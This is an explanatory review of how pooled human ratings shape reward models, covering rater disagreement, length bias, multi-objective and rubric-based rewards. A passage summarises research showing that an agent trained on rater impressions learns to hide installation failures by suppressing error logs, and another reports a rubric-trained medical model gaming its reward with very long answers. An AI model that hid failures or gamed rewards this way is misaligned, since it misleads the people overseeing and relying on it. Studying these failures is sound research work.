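The improvement came from the cautious scores, which penalise responses that divide raters. Learning a range did not help by itself, since the average scores did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model. Penalising divisive responses works well when they are the harmful ones, but in the patient's case it could count against the terse answer with the right dose, which also divides raters.

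A wide range also doesn't show who disagreed or why. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the hidden types of rater in a pool requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices.

### What a pooled label leaves out

Asking for a single winner can hide agreement as well as disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants, so choosing one winner would have discarded another response that a majority accepted.

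The 79% is weaker evidence of different points of view than it seems, because about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses if participants had accepted responses at random at their overall rate of 65%. Their written reasons are better evidence. For a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate practice, and two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between national identity and business norms.

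Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, which would have scored the runner-up instead of discarding it. Their results are better evidence about forced choice. If raters have to pick one response, a rater who finds both fine and a rater who finds only A acceptable will produce the same label.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) concludes that a pooled dataset can contain a scheme of emotions that matches none of the readers who labelled it. The study analysed labels that three readers gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. When one of the two main readers marked fear, the other was 1.52 times as likely as usual to mark anticipation. Yet each of them put both labels on the same passage less often than chance would predict. Pooling their labels would therefore produce many passages marked with both fear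 and anticipation, a combination that each reader tended to avoid.

Keeping the share of votes for each label doesn't solve this. Suppose one of three readers marks fear and anticipation, another marks only fear, and the third marks no emotion. Fear's share is two thirds and anticipation's is one third. The shares are the same if two readers mark only fear and the third marks only anticipation, but then nobody thinks the passage contains both.

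The third reader in the study labelled only 184 passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between this reader and one of the others was 0.08 across the whole book but 0.39 on those 184 passages. Some of the increase may come from the choice of passages, since the two main readers also agreed more on them, but much of the apparent disagreement came from blanks, which are the closest thing in these data to non-attendance. Three readers of one novel can't show how common this is among people who rate AI responses, but their ratings are pooled with the same arithmetic.

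### Compromises that nobody holds

A pooled score can be a good compromise even if it matches nobody's preferences. Suppose the nurse, the copy editor and the safety reviewer each have a different favourite response, but all rank a fourth one second. The fourth response beats each favourite by two votes to one, which gives it a Borda count of 0.67. If the favourites tie with one another, each gets 0.44. The three raters would probably settle on the fourth response if they talked it over. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group, and gives the classic criticism that this can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

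Cycles needn't discredit a pooled judgment either. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people don't usually call majority rule irrational, even though it can rank A over B, B over C, and C over A. They expect a group's choices to follow different patterns from one person's.

Training doesn't always produce a compromise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* considers a pool in which 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want caveats. If the candidate responses are either direct or full of caveats, the pooled score is 0.41 higher for the direct ones. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a direct answer by about 58, so the minority almost never gets the caveats it wants.

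Whether a compromise is appropriate also depends on whose interests the raters represent. Bar-Hillel and Margalit contrast a group choosing for itself with a panel of doctors choosing a treatment for one patient. The doctors may have to vote, but they are all trying to serve the same person, so their decision should perhaps meet the standards for a choice made by one person. Raters who like short answers and raters who like long ones have preferences of their own, so a compromise between them is fair. The copy editor who overlooked the wrong dose was choosing on the patient's behalf, so compromising with that vote would not be fair to the patient.

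## The view that pooled ratings favour the features easiest to notice

Pooling can go wrong even if no two raters have opposed tastes. Suppose each rater cares mainly about a different feature, as the nurse cares about the dose, and also mildly prefers longer answers. Because only one rater judges the dose, averaging divides its weight by the size of the panel. Everyone can see length at a glance, so averaging leaves its weight unchanged. Length can then have the largest weight in the pooled score, even though it is nobody's main concern.

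### Five raters who all notice length

Suppose five raters each give a weight of 1.0 to a feature that no other rater considers, and 0.3 to length. If their preferences are weak, a reward model fitted to their votes learns roughly the average of their weights, which is 0.3 for length and 0.2 for each of the other features.

| Feature | Raters who judge it | Weight each of them gives it | Pooled weight |
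|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tone | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Layout | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Originality | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Length | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If one response is a unit more accurate and a unit shorter than another, the accuracy rater leans towards it by 0.7 and picks it 67% of the time. The other four raters lean away from it by 0.3 and pick it 43% of the time. On average, the more accurate response gets 47% of the votes, so the longer, less accurate one narrowly wins.

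The result depends on how many specialities there are. With three raters, each specialised feature would have a pooled weight of 0.33 and length would rank last, but with four that weight would drop to 0.25 and length would rank first. The result also depends on the raters agreeing about length. If one of the five disliked long answers as much as the others liked them, the pooled weight of length would fall to 0.18, just below the other features.

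Length has the largest weight, but the other features together can outweigh it. A response that is one unit better on all five specialised features gains 1.0, enough to beat a rival three units longer. If all six features vary independently and by similar amounts, length accounts for 31% of the variation in the pooled score and each of the others for 14%. Length matters more if it varies more than the other features or is easier to change. Ease of change is a serious concern in training, because a chat model can add three paragraphs far more easily than it can learn pharmacology.

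### The cost of checking

In the table, the accuracy rater notices every error. Suppose instead that they catch a share q of wrong answers and mistakenly object to a share f of right ones. An error then changes the rater's lean, on average, by (q − f) times the original weight. If q is 31% and f is zero, the accuracy rater's weight drops from 1.0 to 0.31, and the pooled weight on accuracy drops from 0.2 to 0.06, a fifth of the weight on length.

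In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) planted errors in greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, then asked 2,784 people to check them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that were wrong under the definitions shown on the screen. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference, perhaps because the bonus was small, or because people were already trying and the task was too hard.

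Beck and colleagues also varied the effort involved. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy barely changed. The extra work made people more reluctant to mark figures as wrong, but apparently no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. In the formula above, q and f both fell, which would leave the weight on accuracy about the same.

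That effort came after someone had found an error, but in rating AI responses, much of the effort goes into finding out whether there is one. Raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, reported that checking for invented facts took more time and required searching online, which isn't needed to see how long a response is.

Even people asked only to look for factual errors seem to let some pass when the rest of the text is sound. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if its source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human labels follow this rule. They had five AI models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then compared the human labels with the verdict on the worst sentence, which the rule requires, and with the average verdict. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two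 benchmarks, and for three of the five on two others. On the largest benchmark, all five models objected to at least one sentence in 14% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. In a sample checked by hand, 24 of 27 such sentences were confirmed as unfaithful.

If raters of chatbot responses average in the same way, adding seven correct but unnecessary sentences to a three-sentence response with one wrong sentence would help it in two ways. Raters would reward the extra length, and the error would count for less because the share of correct sentences would rise from 67% to 90%. This is only a plausible extension of Zhang and colleagues' result, since they studied yes-or-no labels for summaries.

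### Comparing overall scores with errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the best-known experiment behind this view. It used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowd workers scored each response from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error. The separation mattered because people who had just checked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

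The researchers then fitted a regression to predict the overall scores from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request said had much smaller weights. The four rarest kinds of error, each found in under 1% of responses, had zero weight. The regression method, Lasso, shrinks weights towards zero, especially those of rare errors, so a zero weight doesn't show that raters would ignore an error such as harmful content.

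One objection to this view is that the crowd workers' factual labels were unreliable. When labels miss many errors, a regression underestimates how much those errors matter, even if the people giving overall scores checked carefully. The low weight on facts could therefore reflect careless scoring, poor error labels or both. Rarity doesn't explain it, because the workers marked factual errors in about 6% of responses and refusals in only about 2%.

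The experiment also tested whether raters could judge features separately. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response deserved a low mark for relevance, but the swap didn't make its facts any worse, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked these responses as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgments, a tendency known as the halo effect.

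In a follow-up with 1,500 new responses, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. They checked the facts in 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Style requested | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
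| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found errors in cautious responses about three times as often as in assertive ones, whereas the researchers found them half as often. The researchers' column rests on only about 60 responses per style, so its upward trend could be chance. The gap between the two columns in the bottom row is too large for that. The crowd workers even had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. (The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.)

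If a confident tone makes errors harder to spot, a model can avoid the penalty for a wrong dose by stating it firmly. This is worse for pooling than a uniformly low rate of detection. Across responses, ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and ratings of complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more assured. But responses written under an instruction to be assertive scored slightly higher than those written with no instruction, which suggests that tone itself has some effect.

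### What training does to a missing feature

A low weight on accuracy matters more in training than in ranking finished responses, because training keeps changing the model to raise the score. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out what happens to features that the score omits altogether. In their example, the designer of a recommendation system values four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diverse content and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The designer scores only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is hard to measure.

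Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none of them can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the score helps at first but eventually leaves things worse than at the start, even though the score rises throughout. This happens because, while an omitted feature is above its minimum, the system can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a scored feature, raising the score. If the process settles, every omitted feature must therefore be at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the features compete for resources, if going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, and if the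 minimum of an omitted feature is low enough.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to accuracy in the five-rater example, because accuracy's weight is small but not zero. If the squares of the features have a fixed total, as in the recommendation example, the best-scoring response has features in proportion to their weights. It has 1.5 times as much length as accuracy when length has a weight of 0.3 and accuracy 0.2, and five times as much when the effort of checking has cut accuracy's weight to 0.06. If the features themselves have a fixed total instead, length takes up the whole total. The theorem does apply directly to errors that raters can't detect at all, since their weight is zero.

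An incomplete score can still be useful for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small improvements in the score also improve true value if the score covers the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and if the system wastes no resources. Designers can then pause optimisation, revise the score and continue. Collecting new ratings as a model changes is a version of this, but it only helps if the new raters notice what the old ones missed.

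### What training does to features raters can't see

Sometimes raters care about a feature but cannot observe it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the work by its expected value under that belief. The rater lacks information here, whereas in Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context the reward model lacks it. Standard training on the rater's judgements maximises how good the work looks.

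For any piece of work,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

where at most one of the two errors is above zero. Compare a model trained on appearances with one trained on true value. If they differ, the model trained on appearances looks better on average but is worth less, so its overestimates minus its underestimates must be larger. There are only two ways for that to happen. Raters may overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, at a cost in real value, which they call overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur, assuming that the same work always looks the same to the rater.

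In the paper's examples, an AI agent installs software for a rater who reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the rater is too trusting when the log shows no errors, the agent learns in training to hide failures. If the rater is too suspicious of such a log, the agent learns to print a long one that the rater would rather not read. In a chatbot, confidently stating a wrong dose would be inflation, and burying a right dose under unnecessary evidence would be overjustification. Suspicious raters can therefore end up with longer answers even if they don't like length.

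Developers could correct for this if they knew what raters believe when they see a given log. In four toy tests, training that took the rater's beliefs into account found the best behaviour three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Standard training never found it. But knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough. In the example with suppressed errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the trick, so developers can learn only an average of the two outcomes' values from the votes. In the example with the long log, silence can mean either a successful installation or none at all, but the votes and the rater's beliefs together are enough to tell the values apart.

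### When raters do check

The argument is weakest when enough raters check the facts. In the five-rater example, accuracy outweighs length once more than 30% of the panel judges accuracy, so two of the five raters are enough. The threshold rises to 37% if those raters catch only 82% of errors, and to 97% if they catch 31%. Adding fact-checkers therefore works well for obvious errors but poorly for errors that require specialist knowledge to catch.

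Votes on responses with citations allow a comparison, because anyone can see that a response has citations, but finding out whether they support its claims means opening them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on chatbots that search the web. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected over 20,000 votes on answers about scientific literature, mainly from 102 researchers who had each published at least two papers and had an hour's training. Both teams added features of the responses to a Bradley-Terry model and estimated each feature's weight.

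| Feature | Weight in Search Arena (public) | Weight in SciArena (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Citations that don't | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |

(The second row covers irrelevant citations in Search Arena, and irrelevant or contradictory ones in SciArena.)

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, as the argument predicts, while the researchers penalised bad citations. Expertise may not fully explain this difference, because SciArena also removed formatting and covered a narrower range of questions. The type of question matters too, since the weight on length in Search Arena was only 0.16 for simple factual queries. All these weights are correlations, and AI models judged whether the citations supported the claims.

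A later paper, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), further weakens the case for a length bias among researchers. It re-examined 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that length had no statistically significant effect after allowing for which models wrote the responses, the kind of question, and how much of each response's content was missing from its rival. More citations slightly reduced a response's chance of winning, while more varied sources and more distinctive content increased it. Some of the apparent preference for length in SciArena may therefore have been a preference for content or for better models. Two of the four AI judges tested on the same pairs did strongly prefer longer responses, so a developer who replaced the researchers with those judges could bring the bias back.

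Correctness can also be among the strongest influences on raters. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) examined choices between AI-written explanations and found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which one people preferred. This is evidence against the claim that raters generally neglect facts, although a reader can judge plausibility without checking the facts.

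Rewarding an easily noticed feature also does little harm if that feature tends to accompany quality. In the five-rater example, accuracy and length have pooled weights of 0.2 and 0.3. If only these two features count and they vary equally, the pooled score has a correlation of 0.55 with accuracy when the two are unrelated. This rises to 0.80 when longer responses tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and accuracy, and falls to 0.19 when that correlation is −0.5. But the relationship has to hold for the responses that the trained model will write, and a model that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without making them more accurate. Raters do notice some padding. In Hosking and colleagues' data, overall scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

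## The view that each feature should be scored separately

When overall verdicts favor length more than any rater intended, developers can instead have raters (or AI models standing in for them) score accuracy, tone, safety and other features separately. In this design, called a multi-objective reward model, a model learns to predict each score and a formula combines the predictions. One reason for separate outputs is that ordinary reward models often struggle to capture several features at once, as *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found.

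Scoring each feature separately most directly addresses non-attendance, where raters overlook a feature. A separate question about accuracy prompts the copy editor to check the dose, and developers can choose to give that question only to the nurse. Separate scoring also prevents accuracy from counting for less when few raters judge it, as happened in the five-rater panel.

Pooling can still do harm within a feature. If the nurse gives the wrong dose 0 out of 4 for correctness and two raters who can't judge it give 4, the average is 2.7. Somebody also has to decide how to combine the features. Suppose a reward model scores two responses to another question:

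| Response | Accuracy | Tone | Safety | Total with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A leads by 0.3 on accuracy and B leads by 0.5 on tone, so A wins only if accuracy is weighted more than five thirds as heavily as tone. Weighting the features equally is also a choice that affects the result, since B then wins by 0.77 to 0.70.

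### From two reward models to five scores

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early version of this approach, with two reward models. Raters compared some responses for helpfulness and others for safety, under different instructions, and Meta trained one model on each kind of judgment. The two goals can conflict, since a user may ask for detailed instructions for making a bomb. Meta used only the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used only the helpfulness score.

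Before rescaling, a response that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.14 for safety got an overall score of 0.14. If its safety score had been 0.16, its overall score would have been 0.9. In a test at Meta's chosen threshold, 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe, but the rule caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

Training separate models for safety and helpfulness made little difference on safety comparisons, where the safety model agreed with raters 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the safety model agreed with raters 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%. Meta trained each model partly on the other kind of data.

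Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark specific errors in answers to factual questions. Raters highlighted irrelevant or repetitive text and unsupported facts, and noted missing information. Three reward models learned to detect these errors. One scored each part of a sentence, another each sentence, and the third the whole answer, so the language model being trained received feedback close to where it went wrong.

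Raters agreed more when identifying specific errors than when choosing the better answer, and each task took about six minutes per question. The reward model for missing information ordered 70.9% of its pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. When raters compared answers, they preferred those from fine-grained training in 30.5% of cases and those from overall-preference training in 24.5%, and called the rest ties.

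Wu and colleagues gave relevance, facts and completeness weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. They then varied the weight on relevance and left the other two alone:

| Weight on relevance | Parts of sentences scored as relevant | Sentences scored as factual | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 110 |

Factual accuracy rose by ten points although its weight never changed. This was probably because a lower weight on relevance let the model copy more background from its source passages, which was usually true but often irrelevant. The scores came from the reward models used in training, but a manual check of 30 questions found the same pattern in 24. The trained model's accuracy therefore depends on the other weights as well as the weight for accuracy.

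NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use a fixed list of features. In *HelpSteer* (2023), raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the list but had at least three people score each response instead of one. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model with one output per feature by minimising the squared difference between each output and the raters' score.

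Scoring verbosity is useful even to developers who don't want to reward it, because a model that has to predict verbosity separately can learn to tell length from quality. Scores on a fixed scale also allow comparisons between prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores don't. (Raters' scores for helpfulness and correctness move so closely together, however, that the five outputs may not measure five distinct things.)

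To train a chat model, the HelpSteer2 team combined three of the outputs:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The weights were chosen because they best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. So although the features were rated separately, their weights were based on overall choices between responses.

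The team also tried SteerLM, a method that trains a chat model to write responses with requested scores, without weighting the features. They requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but 2 for complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum can't express a preference for moderate length, because it treats more of a feature as always better or always worse. On one benchmark of multi-part instructions, SteerLM scored 8.28, slightly better than the 8.13 from training on the goodness score, but it didn't do better on every test.

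### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights don't suit varied prompts, because safety should count heavily for a question about explosives and hardly at all for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that sets the weights based on the prompt.

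ArmoRM starts with a backbone, a language model with eight billion parameters that turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, f(x, y). A regression layer then computes 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, each as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training looks for the matrix W that minimises the average of

‖Wᵀf(x, y) − ratings‖²

which is the total squared error across the features. The researchers left the backbone unchanged at this stage, so the task was ordinary linear regression and needed only a standard processor.

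Most of the 19 scores turned out to rise with verbosity, so any sum of them would have favoured long responses. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some of the verbosity score from each of the others:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)

The researchers choose λᵢ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. If helpfulness and verbosity are on the same standardised scale and have an ordinary correlation of 0.6, then λ is 0.6. (ArmoRM uses a rank correlation, but the idea is the same.) A response that scores 1 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity drops to −0.2 for helpfulness, while one that scores 0 for helpfulness and −1 for verbosity rises to 0.6.

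That is right if raters liked the first response for its length, but wrong if it was longer because it contained more useful advice. The correlation is zero only on the reference dataset, and it may return once a chat model learns to write differently.

Finally, a small neural network called the gating layer reads the prompt and produces a weight gᵢ(x) for each feature. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The final score is

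R = g₁(x)r₁′ + g₂(x)r₂′ + … + g₁₉(x)r₁₉′

The gate might produce the example's weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 for a question about medicine, and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for a request for comfort. A response with A's scores would win on the first prompt and lose on the second. The gate learns its weights from pairs of responses with one marked as preferred, using the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays fixed.

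ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. It nearly matched the 89.3 of a HelpSteer2 model more than 40 times its size. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%, and reasoning, where it rose from 86.4% to 97.3%. Accuracy on easier chat questions fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from scoring features separately, because ArmoRM also learned from additional ratings and comparisons.

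### Training one score and many scores together

Detailed ratings are expensive, so multi-objective models usually have less data than models trained on overall choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined the two kinds of data. Their model, SMORM, has one backbone with two sets of outputs. One output is a preference score and the others are feature scores. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

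loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) + ‖predicted feature scores − ratings‖²

The two parts can use different prompts and responses. Both adjust the same backbone, so each kind of data can improve the other kind of score.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, once training has converged, a high preference score guarantees a certain average across the features:

average feature score ≥ c × preference score − ε

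Here c reflects how strongly the features together are associated with a response being preferred, and the proof assumes that this association isn't negative. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error, on the grounds that this doesn't change the direction of the solution. The feature scores and the preference score are then weighted sums of the same internal numbers, so the feature scores can be split into a part that rises and falls with the preference score and a remainder. If the internal numbers are bounded, the remainder can't lower the average by more than ε.

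The theorem guarantees a minimum only for the average of the feature scores, so a response can still score low on accuracy. For example, if c is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, a preference score of 1.6 guarantees an average of at least 0.6. A response with 0.1 for accuracy, 0.9 for tone and 0.8 for safety meets that condition. A second theorem states that, under further assumptions and with enough data, joint training gives both sets of scores a lower squared error than training them separately.

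The experiments mostly support joint training. With a seven-billion-parameter backbone, Zhang and colleagues compared each set of outputs with a model trained on that kind of data alone:

| Preference comparisons | Feature scores, alone | Feature scores, joint | Preference score, alone | Preference score, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 66.0% | 79.9% | 68.5% | 77.8% |
| 400,000 | 76.3% | 80.7% | 76.3% | 79.8% |

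These are accuracies on RewardBench. The gains are much smaller in the second row, although that run also used a different and larger set of feature ratings. An eight-billion-parameter version with an ArmoRM-style gate scored 90.4, matching ArmoRM in that comparison with about one sixteenth of the data.

Zhang and colleagues also optimised a chat model against the scores, using a separate reward model in place of human judgment. On unfamiliar prompts, SMORM outperformed the existing methods they tried. Its preference score alone worked about as well as an average of the preference and feature scores, so feature ratings can improve a reward model even if the final score ignores the feature outputs. Using the preference score alone avoids having to choose weights, but that score still predicts pooled preferences.

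### Rubrics written for each prompt

ArmoRM uses the same 19 features for every prompt. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has replaced fixed lists with rubrics, which are checklists for judging responses to a particular prompt. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, with a reference answer as a guide. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another language model, the judge, marks which criteria a response meets, and

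reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark out of ten, deciding for itself how much each criterion counts. Training with this judge gave a score of 35.9% on HealthBench, a benchmark that checks medical responses against physicians' criteria, compared with 31.7% for a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric and 23.9% for a judge that had neither. The single mark also did better overall than the fixed sum, which Gunjal and colleagues describe as easier to interpret but potentially brittle.

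A weighted sum is brittle partly because easy criteria can make up for a missed important one. Suppose the rubric for the patient's question gives 1.0 for the right dose, 0.7 for the daily maximum, and 0.3 each for mentioning a pharmacist, a clear layout and a friendly tone. A response that gets the dose wrong but meets every other criterion scores 1.6/2.6, or 0.62, while one that gets the dose right but meets no other criterion scores 0.38.

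*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this problem in a model trained on medical rubrics with a weighted sum. The model's HealthBench score on case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether a response makes the right decision for the user. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

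The incentive was visible before training. Adding a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% left the second score about where it was, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss.

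Their full method also cancels the credit for a group if the response meets that group's disqualifying condition, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the second score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. AI judges, not clinicians, gave these scores, but two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Both preferred the trained model's writing, so weighted sums may be most harmful where one decision matters far more than the rest.

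*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more essential criteria. The table applies each rule to the patient's question, with the dose and daily maximum in one group and the other three criteria in another.

| Rule | Wrong dose, everything else present | Right dose, nothing else |
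|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Credit only for complete groups | 0.35 | 0 |
| Zero if an essential criterion fails | 0 | 0.38 |

Grouping lowers the score of the response with the wrong dose, but it gives the other response no credit because the daily maximum is missing. Only the strict rule ranks the response with the right dose first. However, if every response the model tries has the wrong dose, the strict rule scores them all zero, so the reward doesn't indicate which was closest.

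### Who sets the weights?

The main objection to separate scores is that learning their weights from pooled choices recreates the original problem in the weights. ArmoRM's gate is trained on overall verdicts and takes only the prompt as input. Suppose 60% of raters weight accuracy, tone and safety at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the other 40% use 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If their preferences are weak, the gate learns roughly the average, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which no rater uses. B then scores 0.76 and A scores 0.68. If the majority favoured tone only because they never checked the facts, the gate's weights treat that omission as a preference.

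Separate scores are still more useful to developers than a single pooled score. Developers can see that accuracy has a weight of 0.4, for example, and change that weight without collecting the accuracy ratings again. They could also fit the weights to a small set of careful expert choices, since fitting a few weights should take far less data than training a reward model.

Weights that depend on the prompt help when the prompt shows which feature matters. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, reward models could at first infer from the prompt whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness, and a gate could use the same information. But if the nurse and the copy editor disagree about the same question, the prompt can't be used to choose between them. Giving each rater their own weights would require records of who made each choice.

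Weights that change during training are also harder to inspect. Some of the newer methods that *Focal Reward* (2026) surveys adjust them according to how much the model can still learn or which goals conflict. A judge that gives one mark for a whole rubric has no stated weights, although this version worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

Weights are easier to challenge when they are chosen openly. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, gives each part of its rubric a fixed weight from 0 to 3 for each type of task. Anyone who knows the weights can recalculate the reward and argue that safety should count for more. But the developers chose the weights by testing alternatives, so the weights partly reflect what those tests measured.

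A stated weight can also differ from a feature's real influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight times this gain. If accuracy has a stated weight of 0.7 but the judge barely distinguishes right from wrong answers, with a gain of 0.2, accuracy's effective weight is 0.14. Tone, with a stated weight of 0.3 and a gain of 0.9, has a larger effective weight of 0.27. For a judge that answers yes or no, the gain equals q − f, the rate of catching errors minus the rate of false alarms.

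In one test, correcting the scores by dividing each one by its gain reduced the share of response groups that a judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a gain of 0.2 also makes the judge's random errors five times larger. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses. This reduces the influence of extreme scores, but it can't make up for a judge's lack of knowledge about doses.

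Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by setting minimum levels instead of weights. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) question what weights such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. Their method maximises one feature while keeping the others above chosen minimums. In the example with A and B, a developer who wants the best tone with an accuracy of at least 0.7 gets A, and one who accepts 0.5 gets B.

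Setting a minimum score for one feature can also select a compromise that no weighted sum would choose. Suppose one response scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on tone, another scores 0 on accuracy and 1 on tone, and a third scores 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third response always gets 0.45 and one of the first two always gets at least 0.5, so the third never wins. But it wins if the developer picks the most accurate response that scores at least 0.4 on tone.

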